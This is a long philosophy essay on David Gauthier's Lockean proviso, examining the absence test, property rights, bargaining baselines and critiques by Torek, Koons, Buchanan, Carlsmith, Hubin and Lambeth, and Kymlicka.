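# Gauthier's Lockean proviso and bargaining over the gains from AI

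## What does Gauthier's proviso forbid, and what rights does it create?

Contractarianism, which descends from Thomas Hobbes, is the view that moral rules are justified because rational, self-interested people would agree to them. Its defenders try to show that people who want only to satisfy their own preferences would still do better by accepting common rules. They do not assume that people care about one another or already accept some morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls the theory of the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier the most complete and influential contemporary version. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) treats morality as the outcome of a hypothetical bargain, a thought experiment about what rational people would accept.

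The baseline in a bargain is what each party has if they reach no agreement, which Gauthier calls the "initial bargaining position". The cooperative surplus is what the parties can produce together beyond the sum of their baselines. Suppose two farmers would each bring in 10 sacks of grain working alone, and 30 working together. Their baselines are 10 each and the surplus is 10. They bargain only over the surplus, because each keeps their baseline whatever the terms. A person who starts with more will therefore usually end up with more, so it matters a good deal how they got it.

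Gauthier illustrates this with a story that Saar (2021) retells in *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights*. In a society of masters and slaves, the masters spend heavily on coercion to keep the slaves obedient, and the slaves suffer under it. The masters propose to give up the whips and chains if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Everyone would be better off than under slavery. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only that coercion made the deal look acceptable.

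A contractarian can't fix this by declaring slavery unjust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, building moral rules into the starting position leaves less for the agreement to justify. But allowing no limits risks what John Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier proposes the Lockean proviso as a limit that self-interested people would have reason to accept before they bargain, because they hope to cooperate afterwards. It replaces two other possible baselines. One is James Buchanan's natural distribution, which is what each party holds after unrestrained seizure and defence. The other is the threat point, which results if each party carries out its most effective threat.

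### From Locke's river to Gauthier's rule

John Locke held in 1689 that the earth belongs to everyone in common, but that a person may make a piece of it private. According to Saar, Locke required the taker to mix labour with the thing, not let it spoil, and leave "enough and as good" for others. This last condition is the original proviso. In a passage DesRoches quotes, Locke compares such taking to drinking from a river, where one man's good draught does no injury to another who has the whole river left.

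Land is usually scarce, and Locke's condition, read literally, rules out taking anything scarce, since whoever takes some leaves less for the rest. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick therefore kept what he took to be the condition's purpose, to ensure that nobody's position gets worse. On his version, as Hubin and Lambeth describe it in *Providing for Rights* (1988), taking an unowned thing creates no property right if the people who can no longer use it end up worse off as a result.

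Gauthier extended this condition on acquiring property to everything that would-be cooperators do to one another before they have an agreement. He also weakened it, because a flat ban on worsening others' situations would sometimes require people to sacrifice themselves. Paul Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, gives the example of people trapped with a limited supply of air. Each breath shortens the others' lives, and the only way to stop doing harm is to die. A rational person who takes no interest in the others will not accept a rule that requires this. So Gauthier lets people worsen others' situations when they could avoid it only by worsening their own, but requires them to keep the others' loss as small as they can. Hubin and Lambeth think this permits too much, since it allows someone to do enormous harm to another person to avoid a slight harm to themselves. They would also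 require the harm done to be proportionate to the harm avoided.

Gauthier offers a second wording as a convenient way of saying the same thing. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) singles it out as the central formulation: the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". For Gauthier, obeying this prohibition is what it means not to take advantage of people.

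The two wordings are not quite equivalent. Suppose someone can tip rubbish into a pit or into a neighbour's stream, and it makes no difference to them which. Tipping it into the stream needlessly harms the neighbour, so the wording with the exception forbids it. The wording about bettering oneself permits it, because the tipper gains nothing from the neighbour. Hubin and Lambeth call the first wording misleading for this sort of reason and use the second, which is also the one that fits Gauthier's examples.

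On either wording, the rule forbids worsening someone's situation but doesn't require anyone to improve it. Gauthier imagines several Robinson Crusoes, each on a separate island, some strong and energetic and others weak or lazy. He thinks that if each Crusoe lives off his own island, no outcome could be unjust, however unequal.

### The absence test and the polluter

"Better" and "worse" need a point of comparison, and Gauthier's choice of one carries most of the theory. It is the absence test, and it has two halves. Hubin and Lambeth state them roughly as follows:

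- A worsens B's situation by doing x if B would be better off with A absent than B is when A does x.
- A betters A's own situation through interaction with B if A prefers the outcome to what A would have had with B absent.

The first half takes A out of the picture and the second takes out B. They have to differ in this way, because it makes no sense to ask how well A would have done in A's own absence. If U stands for how highly a person ranks an outcome, the proviso forbids x only when both of these hold:

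U_B(A does x) < U_B(A absent)

U_A(A does x) > U_A(B absent)

Harm alone is not enough for a violation, and neither is gain alone. (Critics have found cases where the comparison seems to go badly wrong, such as a cruel slave-owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to a crueller one.)

Gauthier's example is two fishermen on a river. The man upstream dumps his waste in the water, which kills many of the fish downstream. To use invented numbers, the man downstream would catch 10 fish a day if no one were upstream, but the waste reduces his catch to 6. That satisfies the first condition. The man upstream catches 10 a day, and he would catch as many and dump the same waste if nobody were downstream. He gains nothing from his neighbour's presence, so the second condition fails and he does not violate the proviso.

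Most people will find this verdict hard to accept. Nozick would have made the polluter pay, as Torek notes. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, concludes that on this reasoning the polluter would do no moral wrong even if the waste inadvertently killed the man downstream. Gauthier accepts that the polluter does harm, but claims that the polluter isn't *using* anybody, and he thinks using people is what would spoil a later bargain. The verdict holds only while the two men have no other dealings.

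### Powers, labour and imposed costs

Gauthier derives rights by applying the proviso twice, in a procedure that Saar sets out. The first test is whether A would violate the proviso by doing some action. If not, the second test is whether someone else would violate it by interfering. If they would, A has a right to do the action. If they would not, A has only a liberty, which means that A may do it but others may interfere.

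Gauthier first derives a right to one's own body and abilities. If no one else were around, I could use my own powers but not yours. So when I use my powers in your company, I gain nothing from you, but when I use yours, I gain and worsen your situation by interfering with your own use of them. The proviso therefore permits the first and forbids the second, which gives each person an exclusive right to his or her own powers. Hubin and Lambeth attack this argument but consider it a significant contribution, because Locke either assumed the right or based it on theology.

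Gauthier next extends the right to the effects of labour. I cultivate a plot, meaning to eat what I grow. Someone else may have wanted that plot, but my harvest doesn't depend on her, and Gauthier treats her loss as incidental. If she then seizes the crop, she violates the proviso, because she gains by my work and leaves me worse off than I would have been without her.

This right is weaker than ownership. Someone else may take my crop if she pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave me with no net loss. If the crop is worth 10 to me and 30 to her, full compensation is 10. If I could refuse to sell, I might hold out for 25, but the proviso gives me no claim to the extra 15. As Lehning quotes the distinction, Gauthier grants a right *in* the fruits of one's labour, which entitles me to full compensation, but not a right *to* those fruits, which would entitle me to the market price.

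Torek argues that the proviso does not provide even this much. Suppose the good plot yields 10 sacks and the next best yields 6. I take the good one, and my neighbour gets 6. In my absence she would have had 10, so she takes 4 of my sacks. I am now worse off than I would be without her. But she has only got back to 10, so she has not bettered her situation through me and owes me nothing. She has the same defence as the polluter. If I farm badly, she might take my whole crop and still have less than she would have had without me.

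Torek takes this further with a case in which she is allergic to corn and wants only the minerals that my corn drew from the soil. She may carry off the corn, burn it on her own field, and grow wheat in the ash. My corn is the product partly of my labour and partly of land and sunlight, and the rule gives me no special claim to the land or sunlight. I may try to stop her, and she may try to get past me. Both are liberties, which is where Torek's title comes from.

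Gauthier next argues that once people intend to trade with one another, they must fully compensate others for the costs their activities impose. This changes the verdict on the polluter. Torek explains why in a note. The waste reduces the catch downstream, so the man there wants to buy fish, and the man upstream has fish to sell. The polluter now profits from his neighbour's presence and from the damage he has done. Gauthier returns to the two men later in the chapter and tells the polluter, "you lack the right to pollute".

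This looks stricter than the absence test. If trade brought the man downstream up to the equivalent of 11 fish, he would be better off than in the polluter's absence, so under the test as stated the polluter would not have made him worse off. But he would still lose 4 fish a day to the waste. Gauthier seems to want him compensated for that loss without subtracting the benefits of trade. He has a reason to want this, since he thinks a market is fair only when nobody in it can push costs onto others.

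A defender can use this step against Torek's raiding neighbour. If she and I expect to trade, my occupying the good land disadvantages her and leaves her needing to buy grain from me. I should compensate her for that, and she should compensate me for anything she carries off. This seems a fair reply, and it fits Gauthier's view that the proviso binds people only in so far as they expect to cooperate. But it concedes a lot, because my neighbour still ends up with something like her 4 sacks and I still have no exclusive claim to what I grew.

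### Eve's island

The last and most ambitious step is exclusive ownership. Suppose several families live on an island and use all of it in common, and Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. If she owned that part, others could no longer take what she grows there, even if they compensated her fully. They would have to offer terms she accepts.

Gauthier first considers whether Eve violates the proviso by seeking this. She means to better her situation, but she need not worsen anyone else's. If she can count on keeping the land, she can plan and farm it intensively, and so live better on less land. In return, she gives up her claim to the rest of the island. If she doesn't claim too much, the others have more room than before and can also trade with her. The proviso also determines how much she may take, because her holding must not be so large that it leaves the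 others worse off. Torek counts this in the proviso's favour.

Gauthier then argues that interfering with Eve's holding violates the proviso. Someone who restores common use destroys the benefits of her secure holding and gains, if at all, "at the expense of most of his fellows". Someone who simply takes over her plot violates the proviso even more plainly. Eve therefore has a right to her plot. In a passage Lehning quotes, Gauthier concludes more generally that exclusive possession makes specialisation and exchange possible, and that the benefit to everyone is a sufficient basis for ending common use.

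Gauthier uses a different baseline here than in the river case. He compares Eve's situation with what it was under common use, whereas in the river case he compared each man's situation with what it would be in the other's absence.

Torek's main objection concerns the words "exclusive use". If they mean that others have a duty to keep off Eve's land, Gauthier is assuming what he set out to prove. He therefore can't use that duty to establish her security of tenure, which is the source of all the benefits. Torek also argues that checking a duty against the proviso is a category mistake, because the existence of a duty, unlike an action, can't violate it.

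Or the words might simply describe the fact that Eve tells people to keep off and they do. On this reading the argument makes sense, and Torek agrees that Eve does nothing wrong. But he then imagines a man called Proudhon, after the French anarchist who declared that property is theft. Proudhon walks onto Eve's land, takes some of the produce, and fully compensates her for her labour and for the use she had planned. Eve is no worse off than she would be without him. Other islanders may lose if Eve's farm becomes less productive, but Proudhon does not gain *through* them, so he does not take advantage of them. He therefore does not violate the proviso, and Eve has no right to keep him out.

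A defender of Gauthier could argue that Proudhon made Eve worse off because she had been enjoying exclusive use until he disturbed it. Torek replies that the proviso compares her situation with how she would fare in Proudhon's absence, and that whatever she would have earned from other buyers already counts as part of her planned use. Gauthier's text gives some support to a moving baseline. By Lehning's account, the proviso guarantees each person at every stage as much as the previous stage offered. But the stage before Eve's holding was common use, which is roughly what Proudhon leaves her with, so Gauthier could protect the holding itself only by treating it as already hers.

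The step on imposed costs protects Eve better. Torek sets it aside by assuming that someone who restores common use isn't trading with anybody, which is a large assumption on a small island where every family trades with every other. Without that assumption, Proudhon may owe compensation to everyone who loses when Eve's farm declines, and the total could easily exceed what the produce is worth to him. Eve would then be fairly safe in practice, though she still could not turn down a man who was willing to pay all the compensation.

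The more promising defence compares two whole practices, private holdings and common use, instead of checking Eve's action. If every family does better with private holdings, all of them have a reason to adopt the practice, and the charge of assuming the duty no longer applies. Torek objects to this too, in a reply aimed at Nozick. He argues that I am not obliged to follow a system just because it benefits me, since I might have thought of another that also benefits everyone and benefits me more. Citing Samuel Freeman, he also doubts that self-interested people would converge on any one system of property.

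Gauthier can't use a bargain to choose among such systems, because he insists that rights "provide the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement". Lehning, who was not writing about Eve, thinks this is a mistake. He proposes two agreements, one to settle what rights everyone starts with and another to divide the surplus. The first would settle property rights on the island, but it would still need a baseline, and Lehning's proposal leaves open what that should be.

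Torek seems to be right about what follows from the proviso. It supports an exclusive right to one's own powers, at least where someone else's use of them would get in the owner's way, and it supports claims to compensation, which become much stronger once people expect to trade. It does not give anyone a veto over the use of land. Torek does not think this defeats the larger theory, since rational people could still bargain from a baseline with fewer rights, but he leaves open how the result would change. Eve would bring her skills and labour to that bargain but would have no land she was entitled to withhold.

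## How does the proviso change the terms of a bargain, and why would anyone accept it?

Once two parties know their baselines, they have to divide the surplus. Gauthier's 1986 rule for doing so is minimax relative concession. Each party begins with its largest claim, which is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than at the baseline. Both can't have their largest claims, so each gives something up. A party's relative concession is what it gives up as a share of what it stood to gain:

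relative concession = (largest claim − what it gets) ÷ (largest claim − baseline)

A party that gets its whole claim concedes 0, and one that ends up at its baseline concedes 1. Gauthier's rule picks the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. For two parties, this gives the same result as the solution the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, in which each gets the same proportion of the most it could have gained.

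Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, offers a practical reason for such a rule: a scheme is more stable if it makes the smallest gain as large as it can. Some people cheat in any society, and nobody can predict who will lose by it. The members who gain least from cooperating are the most likely to end up with a loss and leave.

Suppose a strong party and a weak party can produce 100 units by cooperating and can transfer units freely. The table shows the rule applied to three baselines.

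| Baseline | Strong starts with | Weak starts with | Surplus | Strong gets | Weak gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Natural distribution | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Threat point | 40 | −20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If bargaining starts from the natural distribution, the strong party can claim at most 90, because the weak party already has 10. If the strong party gets 70, its relative concession is (90 − 70) ÷ (90 − 50), or one half. The weak party can claim at most 50 and gets 30, so its relative concession is also one half. Any other split would raise one party's relative concession above one half.

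The rule is the same in every row. Because units transfer freely, each party simply gets its baseline plus half the surplus, and the best-known rival rule, John Nash's, would give the same three splits. The baseline does all the work. In fact only the gap between the two baselines matters:

strong party's share = 50 + (strong baseline − weak baseline) ÷ 2

This is why making a threat can benefit the strong party. Compared with seizure, carrying it out would leave the strong party 10 worse off and the weak party 30 worse off. That widens the gap between them by 20 and raises the strong party's share by 10.

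The proviso selects the first row. In the second row, the strong party has 10 more than it would have alone, and the weak party has 30 less.

### Buchanan's starting point

James Buchanan preferred the second row. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island without law. If they leave each other alone, one does 6 units of work to get 10 bananas and the other does 5 units to get 12. But each could do better by raiding the other's store, so both put effort into raiding and guarding. They stop adjusting when neither can gain by changing course alone. Buchanan calls their holdings at that point the natural distribution, a term he takes from Winston Bush.

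Buchanan thinks people have no definite bargaining position until they reach this point. They can then both gain by agreeing to fight less. If they are very unequal, he thinks the agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce for the strong and keep a little more than they could get otherwise.

He does see how something like Locke's property rights could emerge. Both sides might settle on "everyone keeps what they produce" because it is a simple rule that is easy to think of. But they will do so only if both prefer it to the natural distribution, and someone who is good at raiding and bad at farming may not.

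### Empty threats and rewards for raiding

Gauthier has two main arguments against letting force set the baseline. The first is that the threats behind such a baseline aren't credible. At the threat point the strong party would get 40, but it could get 50 by ordinary seizure. If it cares only about its own payoff, it won't carry out the threat, so the weak party can ignore it. Gauthier extends this to predation that has already stopped. Fighting brings losses, so once the parties are cooperating, nobody gains by going back to it, and the former victims needn't concede anything to prevent its return.

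The extension depends on whether the strong party can get more by seizure than on the proviso's terms. In the illustration it gets 50 either way, so it breaks even. If it could seize 55, it would gain by going back, and the threat would be credible.

The second argument is that rewarding people for past predation encourages more of it. Koons models this as a game in which two people each decide whether to prey on the other before they bargain. If the bargain ignores the results of predation, both get 3 when neither preys and 2 when either does, so there's no point in preying. If the bargain counts those results, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Each then does better by preying whatever the other does, so both prey and get 2 instead of 3.

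Koons thinks this argument fails because a society could base its terms on a hypothetical fight. The terms would depend on how each person would do in a state of nature with only their natural strengths and weaknesses, not on any weapons or defences they had acquired. Nobody would then gain by arming or raiding, but the strong would still get better terms. In the illustration, the parties could agree on 70/30 without anyone having seized anything.

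Koons's objection is a good one, because Gauthier's argument shows why a society shouldn't reward predation but leaves open whether it should reward the capacity for predation. But Koons himself says that a workable idea of fairness has to be simple and easy to apply, and it would be hard to estimate how everyone would fare in a war that never took place. People would also have a reason to attack others, since that is the easiest way to prove how dangerous they are.

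Paying for past predation has sometimes seemed the lesser evil. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, discusses how Britain compensated slaveowners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833, which arguably avoided a conflict like the American Civil War. He finds the compensation morally troubling and notes that the money remains a source of inherited wealth. The compensation fits Gauthier's argument better than it might seem, because paying slaveowners at abolition gives nobody a reason to acquire more slaves afterwards, although the prospect of payment might have given them one beforehand.

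### Constrained maximizers and unfair terms

A fair agreement is of little use if the parties break it whenever they would gain by doing so. Gauthier's answer is the constrained maximizer, someone disposed to keep fair agreements with others expected to do the same, even when breaking them would bring a gain. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility a person can practically get from dealing with others who have it, and once someone has acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

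The first step assumes that people can tell with reasonable accuracy who is trustworthy. Suppose a person gets 40 with no deal, 50 if both sides keep a deal, and 60 by cheating a partner who keeps it. Everyone else is a constrained maximizer and deals only with people who seem trustworthy. If they recognise an honest person as trustworthy 90% of the time, she averages 49. A cheat who fools them 30% of the time averages 46, so he would do better by being honest. If he fools them 60% of the time, he averages 52 and does better by cheating. On these numbers, honesty is the better choice only if honest people are accepted more than twice as often as cheats.

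All this gives people a reason to keep their agreements but, as Koons points out, not yet a reason to insist on fair ones. A perfectly reliable person might still accept a 70/30 split. Gauthier argues that people who will accept anything better than no deal invite others to demand most of the gains. So he thinks a rational person will refuse terms that reflect past predation, a disposition he calls narrow compliance.

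Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that refusing unfair terms leaves the person who refuses worse off, while the benefit goes to everyone. Koons shows this with a game for three people. Suppose one of my two possible partners is fair and the other demands most of the gains. If I refuse unfair terms, I can cooperate only with the fair partner and I get 2. If I accept them, I can cooperate with both and I get 3. If both partners are fair, I get 5 either way. So accepting unfair terms never leaves me worse off and sometimes leaves me better off. But if everyone reasons like this, people can gain by being unfair, since a person who exploits both of the others gets 6.

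Koons's solution is for people to refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, as well as with anyone who demands them. In a group of three who all do this, a person who starts accepting unfair terms loses both partners, and their payoff falls from 5 to 0. This makes fair cooperation stable, but the game has three other stable outcomes, in each of which two people demand most of the gains and the third accepts. So Gauthier's argument works well for people whose neighbors already insist on fairness, but it gives much less reason to be the first to insist.

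Koons's solution would work for whatever shared idea of fairness people insist on, so he treats the choice of idea as a coordination problem. If two people are choosing between two ideas, they might get 3 and 2 if both adopt the first, 2 and 3 if both adopt the second, and nothing if they adopt different ones. Each prefers a different idea, but both do better by agreeing on either one than by disagreeing. People in this position tend to choose whatever stands out, which is often what they did before. Koons borrows an example from David Hume, in which rowers keep to a rhythm because they have already fallen into it. A society may keep its idea of fairness for the same reason, however arbitrary that idea is.

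Koons thinks the natural distribution is the more obvious baseline, because someone who left the agreement would end up there. Buchanan's remarks about people keeping what they produce suggest that the alternative also has some appeal. If fairness is a matter of coordination, the proviso is one candidate among several, and a society that has already settled on harsher terms has no special reason to adopt it.

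### What happens if the talks fail?

Paul Viminitz (2016) objects that Gauthier uses what each party would have without interaction as the baseline, when the right baseline is what each would have without agreement. The strong party is still there after negotiations break down. If it would then go back to seizing things, the weak party's real alternative to a deal is 10, even though it would have 40 on an island of its own.

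Buchanan made a similar reply to Gauthier's story of the masters and slaves in a 1988 passage that Meadowcroft quotes. He argued that the slave has nowhere to go. The master's advantage existed before any agreement, and the agreement preserves it. Buchanan thought that even if the master originally captured the slave by force, an independent life for the slave was "fantasy, given the presence of the potential master". He concluded that we can't call the arrangement coercive, because there is no feasible alternative to compare it with.

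Meadowcroft thinks this is badly mistaken, since the slave lacks alternatives only because the master removed them. He also argues that Buchanan's wider theory, which requires every holder of rights to consent to a reform, would let slaveowners veto abolition. Buchanan insisted that starting from the status quo implied no approval of it, since "there is no other place from which to start".

Part of this dispute depends on whether the masters could use their whips again. Gauthier is right that the old terms will collapse if the masters destroy the whips and can't get more, because the slaves can then leave. If the masters only lock the whips away, the slaves have good reason to stay, and Buchanan is right about what they will accept. Neither case settles what would be fair. But Gauthier needs to show that accepting his baseline is rational, and he hasn't shown that masters who still have their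 whips would gain anything from it.

Gauthier could reply that the weak have some power too, because they can commit to refusing unfair terms. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that the strong can just as easily commit to refusing fair ones. Gauthier has to show that both sides have reason to commit to the proviso in particular. Showing that the weak do better by committing first isn't enough, since either side would do better by committing first to almost any demand.

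The illustration strengthens the objection against him. If the weak party refuses 70/30 and the natural distribution continues, it gets 10 instead of 30 and the strong party gets 50 instead of 70, so each loses 20. If the strong party refuses 50/50, it still gets 50 and loses nothing, while the weak party loses 40, so the strong party can be much more stubborn.

Carlsmith also finds it odd that Gauthier dismisses threats as empty. A constrained maximizer can bind herself to act against her immediate interest, and if people can bind themselves to keep promises, they can presumably bind themselves to carry out threats. Carlsmith has more sympathy for another of Gauthier's arguments, that threats are bad for both sides, so both might agree in advance to give them up. This argument seems right about the threat point, which leaves both parties worse off than seizure does. It is weaker against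 seizure itself, because the strong party gains by seizing and may not want to give that up.

Gauthier answers that fully rational people look for terms acceptable from every side. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, argues that this assumes what he needs to prove. She thinks that saying bargainers pursue mutual advantage amounts to giving them equal bargaining power, which builds morality into the definition of rationality. I find it hard to see how a defender could avoid this charge where the strong party gains nothing from fair terms. Gauthier himself allows the weak to accept worse terms if fair ones would leave the strong with no reason to deal. He calls this acquiescence, to distinguish it from compliance with a fair agreement.

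### More than two parties

The weak have better prospects when there are several of them. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person and two who are weak but productive. If the strong one demands too much, the other two can make an agreement that excludes him. So nobody can expect to claim so much that the others would do better by agreeing among themselves. Gauthier adopted this limit in later papers. Koons argues that as a society grows, each person's share approaches what their participation adds, and the choice of baseline matters less.

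But people can also join forces to get more than a fair share. In another of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately settle on 2 each. If the first two form a permanent bloc, their baseline rises because they can get 1 each without the third. The same rule then gives them 3 each and leaves the third with 1.5. The proviso doesn't obviously forbid this, since the third person would have nothing if the other two were absent.

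### Gauthier's later revisions

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had stopped defending the details of his 1986 theory by 1993. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013) he replaced its account of rationality. The review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his later view that the orthodox maximizing theory is "mistaken" and should give way to one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Agents in Gauthier's new theory ask what everyone could achieve by acting together and do their part if they expect others to do theirs, whereas constrained maximizers maximize their own payoffs within limits.

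Gauthier also restated the rule for dividing the surplus, which now makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. If the baselines and largest claims stay the same, this gives the same division as the old rule, because a party that concedes 40% of its possible gain keeps 60%.

The new theory gives a clear reason to stop fighting. Under the natural distribution, the two parties in the illustration have 60 units between them, when they could have 100. But dividing the 100 units 50/50, 70/30 or 80/20 would be Pareto-optimal in each case, so the theory still needs a baseline to choose among these splits.

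In 2013, Gauthier defended the hypothetical bargain by arguing that following its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith replies that a self-interested person needn't care about that. The ideal is attractive, but it appeals to people who already have some liberal sympathies.

In 2016 Gauthier added a requirement that interaction be welcome, which he illustrated with farmers and predators. Suppose the farmers would have 40 if left alone, 10 if the predators raided them, and 30 under an agreement that ended the raids. They would welcome the agreement as an escape from the raids, but would rather the predators had never come. Gauthier can therefore answer Viminitz about fairness, because an agreement can improve on the alternative and still be part of a relationship that one side never wanted. But the requirement doesn't give the predators a reason to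 accept less. If raiding brings them 50, they gain nothing by accepting 50 on terms the farmers would welcome. If a good fence reduced what they got from raiding to 45, they would gain 5 by accepting those terms.

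## Does the proviso protect the weak from the strong?

The absence test compares how a victim fares now with how he would fare if the person harming him weren't there, so the result depends on who would take that person's place. Hubin and Lambeth imagine an area with only two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other worse. If the first owner were absent, the second would own all the slaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slave's life is worth 5 under the first owner, 2 under the second and 40 in freedom. The test compares 5 with 2, not with 40, so by its standard the first owner has not worsened anyone's situation.

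One possible repair is to assume that everybody obeys the proviso, which is how Hubin and Lambeth think Gauthier means it. The crueller owner violates it, because without him his slaves would have 5 instead of 2. If he obeys and gives up owning slaves, nobody is waiting to take over the first owner's slaves. Without the first owner, they would then have 40 instead of 5, so he violates the proviso too. But this works only because one owner is crueller. If both are equally cruel, each man's slaves would do just as well under the other, so neither man worsens anyone's situation, and both can obey the proviso while keeping their slaves. Gauthier would do better to imagine all the owners absent together, though he would then need a way to decide whom to group together in other cases.

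It is also unclear how long the imagined absence lasts. If we imagine that the person never existed, a parent could treat a child terribly without violating the proviso, because the child would not exist without the parent. If we imagine the person absent only for a moment, the proviso forbids some ordinary competition. Two people who have helped each other for years might compete for the same object, and the loser would have got it if the winner had been away that day. If the winner also gains a reputation by beating a rival, both conditions for a violation are met.

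Carlsmith describes a strong man called Big and a weak man called Little, stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. Big takes all 10. The proviso allows this because he would have had 10 without Little, so he has not bettered his situation through him. Big then beats Little into growing a garden worth another 5. That gives Big 15, more than he would have had alone, so he violates the proviso. But if the island would have grown 20 units with only one man on it, Big's 15 is less than he would have had alone, and the proviso arguably permits the beatings too. Gauthier's exception for self-protection sets no limit on how much Little may suffer to spare Big the loss of one unit of fruit. Big would owe Little compensation if the two expected to trade, but he has less need to trade because he can force Little to work.

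### Preferences that someone else has shaped

Gauthier judges whether a person is better or worse off by how well an outcome satisfies that person's preferences. Hubin and Lambeth test this with the case of Dr. Demento, whose drug puts people into an eight-hour trance that leaves them as rested as a night's sleep. He makes them work in his laboratory during the trance. They never find out, and their waking lives go on as before. Gauthier can reply that they would still prefer not to be used in this way, so their situation is worse. This is a good reply, but it makes their protection depend on what they happen to want.

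Hubin and Lambeth then describe a father called Manny, who stunts his children's development and trains them to want nothing except to serve him. He lives off their work, and when he dies they have nothing left to live for. Because his presence satisfies their preferences, they count as better off with him than without him. Manny therefore obeys the proviso, though Hubin and Lambeth think he is plainly exploiting his children.

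The same way of measuring can also forbid too much. Old McDonald farms one end of a valley well, and Young McDougal farms the other end badly. Each values being the better of two farmers at 3, having the valley to himself at 2, and being outdone at 1. Either would have 2 without the other, but together McDonald gets 3 and McDougal gets 1. So McDonald violates the proviso just by farming well. If the two later bargain, he has to compensate McDougal for the right to use his own abilities fully, and may end up worse off than if he had lived there alone.

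Gauthier answers that the proviso assumes "mutual unconcern", that is, that people take no interest in how others fare. Hubin and Lambeth reply that anyone who wants to gain should care about having more wealth or strength than their rivals, since it helps in later contests. They also doubt that a bargain among people without such concerns can give real people a reason to accept its terms. The second objection is stronger, because wanting an advantage over rivals purely as a means to other things is compatible with mutual unconcern. These farmers, however, care about winning for its own sake, so Gauthier's answer deals with them, though it makes his theory somewhat less realistic. It doesn't resolve the case of Manny's children, because all their desires are about Manny. If the test ignores those desires, the children have no preferences left for him to frustrate.

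### Kymlicka's charge

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka asks a more basic question, whether the rules would cover the weak at all. According to *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 1)* (2009), a summary of his essay for *The Blackwell Companion to Ethics*, he begins by saying that any moral theory must explain what it demands of people and why they should comply. Contract theories seem to explain both easily, because people have agreed to the demands.

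*The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)* (2009) explains that the Hobbesian version of social contract theory assumes people are roughly equal in their capacity to harm one another, which makes an agreement worthwhile for everyone. Children and people who are old, ill or disabled may lack that capacity, and it seems the others could leave them out. Technology can narrow or widen such differences. Kymlicka also objects that the theory treats rights as a product of the contract, while most people think of them as its foundation. He concludes that the theory is an alternative to morality, not a version of it. The summary disagrees, on the grounds that the theory is meant to overturn common intuitions and still allows for real right and wrong once people have agreed.

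In Gauthier's theory, rights come before the bargain and set its baseline, so the objection about rights has to be restated to apply to it. A self-interested person's reason to respect those rights is still the hope of a bargain, so the rights don't protect anyone with whom no bargain is worth making.

Stark (*Contractarianism and cooperation*, 2009) explains why a much stronger party might not want a bargain. People normally accept common rules to avoid the harm that conflict does. A party that can subdue everyone else can already prevent conflict by force, and common rules would stop it from exploiting the others without giving it anything in return. David Hume accepted this conclusion. He imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never make humans feel their resentment. He thought humans ought to treat these creatures gently but would not "lie under any restraint of justice with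 regard to them".

Power can also affect the terms people get once they are in a bargain. In an example of Stark's, Marty and Mary will share $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty badly needs the money and Mary hardly cares, so she can hold out for $75. Gauthier's division rule requires equal relative concessions. Since both start from zero and either could get at most $100, each gets $50, as long as an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person. Gauthier can therefore limit the effect of bargaining power among people who have already decided to bargain, but Kymlicka's charge concerns the people the others have no reason to include.

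The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester, in *Kymlicka on Libertarianism*, answers Kymlicka's textbook *Contemporary Political Philosophy* section by section but skips the section on mutual advantage. He bases libertarianism on liberty, so he doesn't need to defend a theory like Gauthier's. But he attacks Kymlicka's practice of testing every theory of justice against our considered convictions. Lester thinks these convictions may be mere prejudices that a new theory might correct.

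Gauthier would probably welcome this, since he wrote of "trusting theory rather than intuition". That is a fair response to readers who merely find his conclusions harsh. But Hubin and Lambeth say their cases also cast doubt on whether rational people would bind themselves to his principles, and Gauthier has to answer this objection even if he distrusts intuition.

### Does the case against Nozick reach Gauthier?

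Kymlicka also criticises Nozick for resting his theory on self-ownership, the claim that people own their bodies and abilities. This criticism applies less to Gauthier, because he argues for self-ownership instead of assuming it. But his argument depends on using other people's powers interfering with their own use of them. Dr. Demento's victims were asleep, so he didn't interfere with their use of their powers, and Gauthier had to appeal to their preferences instead.

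G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, points out that most of what people need to live is now private property, and asks why taking it out of common use in the first place was not theft. Nozick's answer depends on showing that the taking made nobody worse off. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two readings of this condition. The undemanding reading requires that people be no worse off than they would be if there were no ownership at all, while the demanding reading requires that they be no worse off than they would be without that particular piece of ownership.

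The demanding and undemanding readings can differ greatly. Suppose two families share an island and get 10 each. Either could enclose the better half, which would give the encloser 18 and the other family 12. If the first family does so, the undemanding reading is satisfied because the second family is better off than under common use. Under the demanding reading, it matters that the second family might otherwise have enclosed the land itself and got 18.

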